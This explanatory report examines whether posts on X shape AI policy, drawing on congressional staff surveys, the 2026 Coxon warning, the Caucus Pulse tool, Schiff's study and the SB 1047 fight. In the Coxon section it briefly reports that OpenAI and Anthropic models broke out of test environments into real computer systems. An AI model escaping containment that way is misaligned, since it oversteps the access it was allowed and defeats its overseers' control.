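# Does posting on X influence AI policy?

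## Do posts on X reach congressional staff, and do they change what officials say?

X, the social network called Twitter until 2023, is one of the main places where people argue in public about artificial intelligence (AI) policy. Researchers at AI companies and universities post there, as do advocacy groups, journalists, think tanks and members of Congress. Many hope to influence government, as supporters and opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, did in 2024. They disagree about whether posting works, partly because they mean different things by "influence".

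In Congress, a staffer often sees a post before the politician does. A member's office has policy staff, who study issues and advise on bills, and communications staff, who deal with the press and run the member's social media accounts. A post that the press secretary sees may never reach the colleague who covers technology.

This section distinguishes three outcomes: reach, attention and decisions. Reach means that an official or staffer sees a post or its content, as when a legislative assistant reads a researcher's thread. Attention means that an official starts talking about an issue, or talks about it more. In September 2026, for example, Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress on AI after a researcher's warning spread on X. A decision is a change in a bill's text, a vote, a veto or an executive action. Social media came close to producing one in the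 winter of 2011–12, during the fight over two online piracy bills, SOPA and PIPA. FedScoop's *How your tweets and Facebook posts could influence policy* reports that a number of lawmakers withdrew their support after opposition grew on several platforms.

### How a post gets to an office

A post can reach congressional staff by at least five routes. A staffer may see it in their own feed or in the replies to the member's account. The office may monitor X systematically. A journalist may report on the post, or a colleague may forward it.

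Congressional staff do use the platform. The Social Media Monthly's *Congressional Staff Love To Tweet* reports a poll that the Public Affairs Council and the polling firm Morning Consult ran when X was still called Twitter. Among congressional staff, 68% spent at least half an hour a day on the site. (The poll covered 173 people, some of them in federal agencies, so the congressional figures rest on a smaller number.) But the same staffers ranked social media posts last when asked which advocacy methods work. Posts were rated effective by 57%, compared with 81% for think tank reports and 83% for personal visits to Washington. That gap is relevant to a think tank that has to choose between finishing a report and promoting it.

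In *How Congress communicates*, an interview with Grossmann (2023), the political scientist Annelise Russell described congressional Twitter as "a very inside baseball game", watched by people who work in or around Washington politics, including lobbyists and nonprofits. Offices use it to get the attention of journalists and the bookers who choose guests for cable news, and they use Facebook to reach constituents. In *The Use of Twitter in Congressional Campaigns*, which drew on interviews with candidates and staff and data on who followed whom, Macdonald (2020) similarly found that election campaigns used Twitter to talk to fellow elites. Macdonald found no evidence that it brought politicians closer to their constituents. These findings give some support to the complaint that posts on X mostly reach insiders, but the complaint is a weaker objection for AI policy because some of those insiders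 advise on bills.

Good evidence also links posting on X to national press coverage. *All the Tweets Fit to Print* (2026), a working paper, matched about 1.5 million tweets by members of Congress with 1.4 million news articles from May 2021 to July 2023. More tweeting was associated with more national coverage of the member, but not more local coverage. Reporters may treat a researcher's thread differently from a politician's tweets.

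There is little evidence on how congressional staff forward social media content to policy staff and legislators. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonpartisan organisation that studies and trains congressional offices, has a course that covers this practice, according to the outline in SHEA's *#SocialCongress*. Offices evidently do forward such content, but the outline doesn't show how often.

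### What staff said about replies

The Congressional Management Foundation also ran a survey, reported in *#SocialCongress 2015* (2015), that still bears on the second route, replies to a member's account. It questioned communications directors, legislative directors and legislative assistants online in July and August 2014. Of the 116 responses, 53% came from communications staff and 47% from policy staff; 83% came from the House. When asked how many similar comments on a post it takes for the office to pay attention, 35% said fewer than ten and another 45% said between ten and thirty. The survey got wide press coverage in 2015. Worland, in *Here’s How Many Tweets It Takes to Get Your Congressman’s Attention*, told readers that getting noticed might not be all that difficult.

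But the question concerned comments under the member's own posts. A thread that an expert publishes on their own account doesn't appear in those replies, even if thirty people share it. Staffers were also less likely to review older comments. The Benton Institute's *Can social media change the way lawmakers connect with constituents?* reports that 54% would review a comment from six hours earlier, but only 23% would review one more than a week old.

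Staff also wanted to know whether the writer was a constituent, but they often could not tell. Only 36% agreed that most posts gave them enough information. Clearer identification would not help an AI researcher in San Francisco who posts to a senator from Ohio, because the researcher is not a constituent. Many respondents did think that constituents' posts would have "some" influence on an undecided member. This is the survey's closest evidence on whether posts affect decisions, and it consists of staffers' opinions about their own bosses in 2014. Neither this survey nor the Public Affairs Council poll covers the platform since it became X.

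### The Coxon warning

In September 2026 Congress reacted to a post on X within a day. On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that Coxon had quit after four months and given up his equity in the company. Several current employees backed him, including Evan Hubinger on X. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

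Lawmakers clearly paid attention. On the Wednesday, Luna called for a special session in a post on X. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The same day, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Sanders would hold a bipartisan briefing for senators the following week. By Friday, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Staff at AI companies had issued warnings before, but BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report, described this reaction as broader and said it included lawmakers who do not often engage forcefully in debates about AI.

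Evidence that the post changed decisions is harder to find. Solender reported that House leaders showed little urgency. The House had four more days in session before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres. Senator Ted Cruz did point to a bill on catastrophic AI risks that he was writing with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Coxon's post cannot have prompted that bill, because Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

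Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found no agreement in Congress on what to do by the following Monday, even though the heads of the AI companies had seemed to support regulation over the weekend. President Trump had largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, according to Hallas (2026) in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into political intransigence. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill that month, and *Reason* magazine was still discussing it as a proposal in November 2026.

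The warning also reached people it did not persuade. One senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, saying it would save staff the trouble of learning the subject.

The episode is good evidence that a post on X can set off a burst of attention in Washington, but other events may also have contributed to the reaction. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The day after Coxon posted, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, and an election was eight weeks away. Coxon was also giving up a job at one of the companies he accused, an advantage that few people who post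 about AI policy share. His case is therefore poor evidence of what an ordinary thread by a think tank analyst will do.

### Inside one office: Caucus Pulse

Outsiders rarely see what congressional offices do with posts on X. The Washington Sun got a partial view in November 2026, when it found the source code of a program named Caucus Pulse in a public repository. A staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had built it, largely with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to the summary of the Sun's findings in *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026), the program collected posts from hundreds of accounts through paid access to X and processed 114,647 of them in roughly six weeks, or about 2,700 a day. It tracked factions among House Democrats, flagged racist attacks on Jeffries, logged which members defended him and drafted one-liners for use against Republicans.

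The accounts the tool monitored belonged mostly to House lawmakers and journalists. A think tank's thread would usually have entered the system only if a reporter or a member of Congress repeated it.

In September, after a former Anthropic researcher (evidently Coxon) resigned and issued a public warning, the staffer's program produced a memo on how Jeffries should respond. It recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". Because Anthropic had given money to Democrats, it also advised Jeffries against repeating the researcher's warnings. The warning had reached a staffer's software, but the advice was based on party interest, and the account doesn't mention the warning's merits.

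None of this establishes that the memo influenced anyone. Jeffries' office said that he did not know about the program and never used its material, and described it as a staffer's short-lived experiment "in a personal capacity". That September, Jeffries said publicly that Congress needed "to begin to act urgently" on AI, which is more supportive of action than the memo's advice but compatible with holding hearings. Jason Goldman, a former chief digital officer in the Obama White House, pointed out that compiling clips, the practice behind the tool, is a well-established job in political communications.

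### Does Congress follow the public on AI?

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested whether attention to AI in Congress regularly follows discussion of it on X, which single episodes cannot show. Using data from January 2017 to December 2019, he represented the public with 4.9 million tweets tagged #AI, Congress with the 1,477 tweets about AI among all those by its members, and the media with 5,773 *New York Times* articles.

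Schiff then used lists of keywords to sort the messages by issue frame, meaning the aspect of AI they emphasized. The innovation frame covers economic growth and industry, the ethics frame covers issues such as bias, rights and safety, and the competition frame covers rivalry with China and national security. A message could have several frames or none. The ethics frame appeared in about 5% of the public's tweets and 28% of Congress's.

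Next he counted messages by week and estimated, in essence, the equation

C = a + b × P + error,

where C is the number of congressional tweets about AI in a given week, P is the number of public ones in the same week, and b measures how far the two move together. The error term allows for trends and for carry-over from one week to the next. Schiff reported the result for a rise in P of one standard deviation, which is a typical week-to-week departure from the average. Such a rise went with 1.49 more congressional tweets, on a baseline of 6.66 a week, and 1.49 / 6.66 is 22.4%. (The baseline is oddly low, since 1,477 tweets over three years would average about 9.5 a week. Measured against that figure, the rise would be about 16%.)

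| Frame | Extra congressional tweets a week | Baseline | Rise | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 1.49 | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 2.28 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the overall result and the innovation frame meet that threshold. The ethics estimate is not small, and with so few congressional tweets the study could easily have missed a real link. Still, the study doesn't provide evidence that the public is especially able to make Congress talk about the ethics of AI.

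In the reverse direction, a one standard deviation rise in congressional tweets went with 753 more public tweets on a baseline of 31,322, or 2.4%. The gap between 22.4% and 2.4% is weaker evidence than it looks that the public leads Congress, because a comparison within a single week can't show which came first. If two series rise and fall together, the link is about equally strong whichever one the analyst treats as the cause, and the p-values (0.003 and 0.002) are almost the same. The percentages probably differ so much because Congress's count is very small and varies a lot for its size, while the public's is large and fairly steady.

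Schiff's second method, vector autoregression, gives better evidence about the direction of influence. It predicts each of the three series from the previous two weeks of all three. Public tweets also predicted later congressional tweets in this analysis, both overall and for innovation. They accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and Congress had no such effect on the public.

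Even this does not rule out the influence of outside events. If the White House announced an AI programme, people who follow #AI might post about it that afternoon and a congressional office the following week. The public would appear to lead Congress, although both were reacting to the same news. Schiff warns against a causal reading for reasons like this, but argues that few events would reach either group except through the media, which the second model includes.

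All these calculations count tweets by members of Congress, so the study measures attention. A member who posts about AI and jobs may later support a bill, oppose it or forget the subject, and the data would look the same. #AI users are also not a sample of policy experts, and Schiff thinks they probably differ from the academics and civil society groups who specialise in AI ethics. No single account can produce a one-standard-deviation change in a weekly flow of 31,000 tweets.

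*Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019), an earlier and broader study, found less influence for the general public. The researchers analysed 651,116 tweets by members of the 2013–14 Congress, used a statistical model to sort them into 100 topics, and kept 46 political issues. They compared Congress with random American users, "attentive" users who followed major news outlets, and supporters of each party, identified by the politicians they followed.

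Barberá and colleagues found that members of Congress followed the public's attention to issues more than they led it, but that they mainly followed their own supporters. When Republican supporters gave an issue ten percentage points more of their attention for a day, members of both parties gave it about three points more in total over the next fifteen days. Attentive users had a smaller influence, and there was little evidence that the general public had any.

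Schiff presents his result as partly contradicting theirs, because in his data the public does lead Congress on AI. The conflict may be smaller than he suggests, since someone who tagged a tweet #AI in 2018 had already shown an interest in the subject and resembles the attentive users more than the random ones. If so, both studies suggest that Congress notices people who care about an issue.

The findings of Barberá and colleagues do not establish that members of Congress learn what the public cares about from X. Barberá and colleagues use tweets to measure what people care about, and say outright that they are not testing whether Twitter is a useful tool for setting the agenda. They regard the news media as the main channel between politicians and the public. A member who learned of the public's interest from a newspaper or at a town hall meeting would look the same in the data as one who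 read the posts.

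## What part did X play in the fight over SB 1047?

SB 1047 is a better test of whether posts on X change decisions than the studies of Congress, which measured only attention. People argued about the bill on X for months, and the legislature kept a dated record of every amendment and vote.

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Its final version applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack causing over $500 million in damage. They would also have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety (a research and lobbying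 nonprofit), the youth organisation Encode Justice and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security Project Action. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. So did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, often called a16z, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups.

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The Assembly amended it five times and passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, a count that the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) confirms. The Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

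### What critics raised on X

Criticism on X was already varied by the spring. *Summarizing 11 different problems with SB-1047* collects objections posted on X between 28 April and 5 May, which its compiler found by searching for the bill's number. It sorts posts by 35 people, including Martin Casado of a16z, under 11 headings. The longest list has 11 posts about harm to small developers and to open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Nine posts are predictions that companies would leave California or that its economy would suffer, and five are complaints that the bill would be hard on developers. The collection contains only criticism, so it can't show how opinion on X was divided.

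Some of these worries were sound. As late as 16 May, the bill let anyone keep altering another company's model without becoming liable for it, which Brookings considers a real problem. That would have given companies a good reason not to release their models openly. The final bill also covered models that someone had spent more than $10 million altering. Early versions defined the covered models by computing power alone, and because computing gets cheaper, the bill might eventually have covered smaller companies. Wiener later added a test based on cost.

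Other objections were overstated or impossible to check. The claim that the bill applied directly to ordinary startups was wrong, because few startups spend close to $100 million on training a model. Predictions that companies would leave California were guesses, and the veto meant they were never tested. Wiener replied that the industry had made the same prediction about the state's 2018 privacy law, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

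One worry about open source remained after all the amendments. People can cheaply remove the safeguards from an openly released model, so a jury might have decided that a developer failed to take reasonable care by releasing a dangerous one.

X let critics object in public without a lobbyist or a hearing. Wiener had noticed the posts by 20 May and was inviting critics to propose changes. But the Senate passed the bill almost unanimously the next day, about two weeks after the period the collection covers.

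Some objections first reached the legislature through direct conversations rather than posts on X. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, Chris Lengerich, whose account appears in the collection, said that he and others had already been talking to Wiener's office. They decided to be "much more public" because they were dissatisfied with the changes Wiener had made. Going public was a way to put pressure on his office.

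### The claim that developers could go to jail

The best-known claim about the bill was that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse their software. The claim grew out of a clause that, until August, required developers to certify each year, "under penalty of perjury", that they were complying with the bill (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). Perjury is the crime of lying in a sworn or certified statement.

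Lengerich reasonably objected that perjury usually concerns statements about the past, whereas this clause would have required developers to judge a model's hazards before training it. An honest developer might well hesitate to sign such a forecast under penalty of perjury.

The jail claim may not have started on X. The collection of posts from early May has no heading for jail or perjury, and only two of its posts concern regulation and enforcement in general. The tone worsened after the Senate vote, when "online vitriol exploded", according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), an item in Politico's California newsletter. Brookings quotes one extreme version of the claim, in which a state agency would jail developers for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". A formal letter also left out the detail that perjury requires a lie, so the short format of posts may not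 be why they omitted it.

That letter came from Y Combinator in June, and more than 130 startup founders signed it. They wrote that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The letter was addressed to two Assembly committee chairs, Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, so Y Combinator did not need X to reach the people handling the bill. X could add an audience of developers and founders who would never read a letter to a committee. Kalra and Bauer-Kahan both voted for the bill in August, after the clause had been removed.

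Wiener answered publicly on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He listed the letters, podcasts, social media posts and website where the two firms had made their claims, and complained that they had spread them to founders and the general public. This is the clearest sign of what social media added at this stage, since a private correction to two committee chairs would not have reached that audience. Wiener wrote that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model were not perjury. A few days later he told Goldman that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

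The dispute continued after the reply. In an interview with Lawfare (2024), Wiener said that some people at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) kept telling developers the bill would send them to prison. The firm itself responded with *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a 14-page letter dated 2 August. By then, the two sides were conducting much of the legal argument by letter, which gave them room to discuss what the clauses meant.

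Wiener was right about the law. Brookings explains that a California court can convict someone of perjury only if they willfully state as true something they know is false. A developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not meet that test. Prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and convictions are rarer still, although some critics worried that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the clause. Brookings published this analysis on 27 September, more than a month after the clause was removed from the bill. By then it could have helped Newsom at most, because it came too late for the legislators who had been hearing the claim since June.

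### Who changed the bill?

In August, Wiener's side replaced the perjury penalty with California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Even *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in the hostile newsletter From the New World, acknowledged that the bill had "genuinely improved" on criminal liability, but complained that the change should have come in April. Brookings thought the change might make little practical difference because perjury convictions are so rare.

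This is the best evidence that the public campaign changed a decision. Brookings concludes that misconceptions about the bill generated opposition and that amendments accommodated it. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) calls the perjury penalties "arguably extraneous" and says they helped make the bill a target for criticism. If the penalties were extraneous, Wiener lost little by dropping them, and a loud and partly false campaign may have been enough to make him do it. But the campaign also included a letter to committee chairs, podcasts and lobbying. Nobody has shown that Wiener would have kept the clause without the posts on X.

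The bill's safety standard changed in a similar way. The bill had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, and stated that this did not mean certainty. Opponents, including Caltech researchers in a letter, still described it as a demand for near-proof of safety. The final bill required "reasonable care" instead, a standard with centuries of precedent. Brookings thinks the misrepresentation likely contributed to this change, which probably made the bill less strict but easier for a court to apply.

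The most important amendment has a much clearer origin. Anthropic asked that the state's attorney general be able to sue only when a catastrophe was imminent or had already happened, and Wiener agreed. Earlier versions had allowed lawsuits over negligent safety practices before any harm. Anthropic also wanted to drop a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and the final bill replaced it with a smaller board. Anthropic had unusual leverage because it was one of the few companies the bill would regulate and was offering support in return.

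Speaking at Y Combinator in July, Wiener did thank people in the open-source and AI communities for critiques that had led to amendments, according to The Markup. Those critiques could have reached him in several ways. He had held a town hall at GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng had given him feedback on a call, though Ng didn't think the resulting changes met the concerns. Wiener also told Goldman that the industry had hired "some excellent lobbyists" who tried to engage constructively. All of these were more direct ways to propose a specific fix than a thread on X.

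### How opponents reached Congress and the governor

Opposition from members of Congress mattered because they, like Newsom, were Democrats. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, sent Wiener her objections in a letter of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener replied that this was the first he had heard of her concerns (*Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, 2024). On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other House members from California wrote to Newsom. House Science Committee Democrats also wrote to the Assembly Speaker, Robert Rivas, who voted for the bill.

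An op-ed probably did more than any post to give the opposition academic authority. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known as the "godmother of AI", wrote in Fortune in August that the bill's shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI, because developers can't switch off a model that others have downloaded. The House members cited the op-ed in their letter to Newsom, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, cited it in her own statement against the bill, calling Li one of the top AI thinkers in the world. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members in its own letter.

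Li's claim had some basis in the bill's text, though supporters called it false. Wiener had amended the bill on 20 June to limit the shutdown requirement to copies and modified versions that the developer controlled. Another phrase still applied the requirement to "a covered model" without that limit, and Brookings judged the result ambiguous. The final amendments resolved Li's objection by fixing the wording, but Li remained on the list of opponents.

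Some critics think the whole chain began with a16z. Lovely argues in *Lies and deception* that the firm started misleading claims, which more reputable people then repeated until politicians cited them as fact. The later links are well documented, because Pelosi and OpenAI named the people they were relying on. There is much less evidence for the link between a16z and Li. Lovely notes that the firm had invested in Li's AI company, so the two had a connection outside X. Li may also have read the bill and reached the same conclusion independently.

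The House members also made at least one mistake of their own. They wrote that the bill would require companies to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. The bill's supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill contained no such requirement and that the guidance had come out in July.

Opponents also had more direct ways to reach Newsom. Lovely reports that a16z hired one of his closest advisers as a lobbyist. In October 2024, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote that the investor Ron Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election and had apparently lobbied against the bill. Alexander thought something similar was probably true of two other wealthy opponents, Reid Hoffman and Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan. The donations are on record, but Alexander's view that they decided the veto is an inference,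 and he relied on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters.

Newsom may not have needed much persuading. At an AI symposium in May, before most of the campaign, he warned that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it regulated too much. He also said the state had an obligation to lead.

### The veto and the arguments on X

Newsom's stated reason for the veto differed from the main complaints on X. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Critics on X had mostly worried that the bill would hurt small developers, so he was probably not repeating their argument when he objected that the bill left small models out. He also could not have cited the threat of jail, because the bill no longer contained the perjury clause.

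Newsom's reasons overlapped somewhat with the critics' arguments. He also mentioned the risk of curtailing innovation, which critics had raised everywhere, including on X. One of Alexander's sources read the veto message as a call to regulate the uses of AI instead of the models themselves, which many opponents had asked for. Lofgren's objection that the bill relied on arbitrary thresholds with no scientific basis is probably the closest match to Newsom's complaint about size.

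A veto message is a public justification and may leave out the real reasons. Alexander didn't believe Newsom's, and pointed out that almost nobody had opposed the bill for regulating too few models. If he is right, the message doesn't rule out that posts on X affected Newsom. But allies, donors and members of his own party were asking him for a veto, and they seem a more likely explanation.

People on both sides of the fight thought X played a fairly small part in the outcome. Alexander wrote that a16z's campaign "got most of the Twitter buzz", but that the firm was only one of several major opponents and perhaps not the one with the most political clout. Lovely gave the campaign much more credit, saying it brought exceptional attention to a state bill, but Lovely's account also covered the firm's lobbying and its appeals to politicians.

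Opponents described a broad revolt. Pirate Wires (2024) reported in August that leaders from Silicon Valley, academia and Washington had come out against the bill in white papers, op-eds and letters. From the New World listed Pelosi, House Democrats, well-known professors and hundreds of startups among the opponents. The opposition plainly went well beyond one firm's posts, though these accounts flatter the opponents, and some of those people were citing each other. But Californians in general favoured the bill, by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording the two sides had worked out together.

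Supporters used X too. Elon Musk, who owns the platform, endorsed the bill there in late August. Alexander valued the endorsement because Musk was hard to portray as an enemy of technology or a friend of big government. He gave much of the credit to Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, who also advised Musk's AI company. If that is right, the endorsement came from a personal relationship, and X made it public. The Assembly passed the bill that week, but it had already cleared its last committee by 11 votes to 3, and Newsom vetoed it despite Musk's support.

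After the veto, Rob Wiblin, a host of the podcast *80,000 Hours*, asked on X whether people worried about catastrophic risks should ally with unions and other critics of AI to support a much broader bill. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who later supported a narrower bill, SB 53, quoted the post in an essay arguing for compromise. The post helped shape a discussion of strategy among people who work on AI policy, though no official was involved.

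### Reach, attention and decisions

The posts reached Wiener, the bill's author, and he spent time answering them. Most people who post about AI policy can't expect that, but Wiener was easy to reach because he represented San Francisco, where many of the critics worked, and had asked for feedback.

An effect on votes is harder to find. The bill passed the Senate comfortably in both May and August, but opposition grew from one vote to nine, even though amendments had weakened the bill. Support fell by only two votes and six more senators voted in August, so most of the new opposition probably came from senators who had not voted in May. By August, senators had also heard from Pelosi, eight members of the House and several of the largest technology companies.

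The removal of the perjury clause is the most plausible case of posts on X helping to change a decision. Critics' warning about jail was simple and alarming, they repeated it in many places, and Wiener could answer it by removing a clause he did not much need. Most of these critics still wanted a veto afterward, and the evidence that they got it through X is weak.

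## Does X make the AI policy debate cruder and more divided?

People on both sides of the fight over SB 1047 complained about the tone on X. Critics of the platform go further, claiming that X rewards attacks over substance, that the attacks divide people who would otherwise find common ground, and that the division harms policy or the people who post. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a hostile post may spread widely without changing its readers' opinions of each other.

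### Do attacks spread further?

Tweets by members of Congress get more retweets when they contain a political attack. Fine, Smith and colleagues (2025) found this in *How negativity and policy content drive the spread of political messages*, which examined more than 1.4 million such tweets. Tweets about Donald Trump and some "culture war" issues also got more retweets, even after the researchers controlled for tone. Most tweets contained no attack. But on healthcare, the environment, infrastructure and the military, tweets with an attack got more retweets and tweets without one got fewer. Members who want a larger audience for their views on these topics therefore have some reason to include an attack.

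Attacks may not be the best way to get attention, though. Complexity Science Hub's *Study reveals in-party positivity drives online engagement more than out-party hostility* describes research on Twitter during Spanish elections, in which support for a user's own party drove more engagement than hostility to other parties. The two findings are compatible, because attacks can get more engagement than neutral messages but less than messages supporting a user's own party. Neither finding suggests that a careful analysis of a bill would get much engagement.

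X's software also affects what people see. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment run in the summer of 2023. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, discussed it on *Lawfare Daily* (DiResta, Lubin and colleagues, 2026). The team randomly assigned active X users in the United States to one of two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The algorithmic feed contains posts that X selects and orders, including some from accounts the user doesn't follow. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

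Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so their responses show the effect of turning the algorithm on. Responses from the other 3,759 show the effect of turning it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
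| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policies and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant except the last, but none of the effects of turning it off were. The significant effects are small but not trivial. For example, about 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues think turning the algorithm off had no significant effect partly because it had already led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterward. People who had chosen the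 chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure.

The last row is the most relevant to the charge that X makes the debate more divided. It covers affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The algorithm didn't measurably widen that gap, but the experiment only compared two X feeds. If both were full of hostile posts, switching between them would show no difference even if X as a whole made people angrier.

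Another experiment on X suggests that hostile posts do affect users' feelings towards the other party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers moved posts expressing partisan animosity up or down in people's feeds. After a week, users' feelings had changed by about as much as affective polarisation normally changes in three years. The researchers measured outcomes only during the week and on the day after, so the effect may have faded quickly.

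It is less clear whether X's algorithm itself favours attacks. It probably does, because attacks by politicians get more retweets and the algorithm favours popular posts. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Political activists wrote 27% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 22% in the chronological feed, while news organisations wrote 11% and 27%. But the study labelled posts by political leaning and type of account, not by tone, so it did not test whether the algorithm favours attacks. An earlier audit, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), also found less news in the algorithmic feed, but that news was less extreme and slightly more reliable.

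None of these studies looked at a small community of experts, where much of the AI policy debate on X takes place. Members of Congress write partly for their party's supporters, who can enjoy an attack without knowing them personally. AI researchers may care more about the opinions of thirty colleagues and a few congressional staffers, who might think less of them for an unfair attack that strangers would share. A retweet count doesn't show which of these audiences saw the post. The feed experiments also measured feelings about Democrats and Republicans, but the camps in AI policy cut across the parties. Wiener and Pelosi, for example, are both Democrats but took opposite sides on SB 1047.

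### Did X create the camps?

Two people deeply involved in the SB 1047 fight described its tone very differently. Speaking to Goldman in July 2024, Wiener expressed surprise at "how toxic the division is" and compared it to the feud between the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. He was reacting to letters and podcasts as well as posts.

By October 2025 Wiener was blaming X more directly. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he called the accusations that he had drafted the bill in secret "conspiracy-brain", which he said was especially bad on X. He said the fight began when a few large accelerationist accounts "had a meltdown about it on Twitter". (Accelerationists want AI development to go ahead quickly with little regulation.) He called the experience exceptionally painful and said he had lost supporters because of it.

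But Wiener's own account also shows that the outburst he complained about was useful, because it brought him the attention he had been trying to get. He had published an outline of the bill in 2023 and texted the link to venture capitalists and other people in technology, but hardly anyone responded. After the bill itself came out, he said, there were about three months of near silence. Some people had noticed it early. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he began writing against the bill about a day after its text appeared in February, but his newsletter evidently didn't cause the same stir. The large amendments came after the reaction on X.

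Ball viewed the debate much more favorably. In a 2024 essay, "The AI Republic of Letters", he called it "among the most elevated and nuanced" he had seen in his career in public policy, according to a summary by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sits. He described the people who worried about AI catastrophes as mostly honest and acting in good faith, though he found some of the podcasts and online posts overwrought. He also warned that the debate might get less pleasant as more money and government became involved.

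Both men could be right. Ball was comparing AI with his earlier work on issues such as New York's public transport, which had brought him extreme hostility, sometimes including death threats, so the AI debate could seem civil to him and still be hostile. Ball also opposed the bill and was praising its supporters' conduct, while Wiener had mostly faced attacks from its opponents. A legislator whose name is on a bill will probably see more abuse than an analyst who writes about it.

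Ball's later change of position is better evidence that the camps could still find common ground. He was "quite starkly opposed" to the first version of SB 1047 and moderately opposed to the last, but in 2025 he supported its successor, SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. Ball gave 80,000 Hours several reasons. After OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, he concluded that AI was advancing faster than he had thought. He also said that he and the people behind SB 1047 had come to understand each other better.

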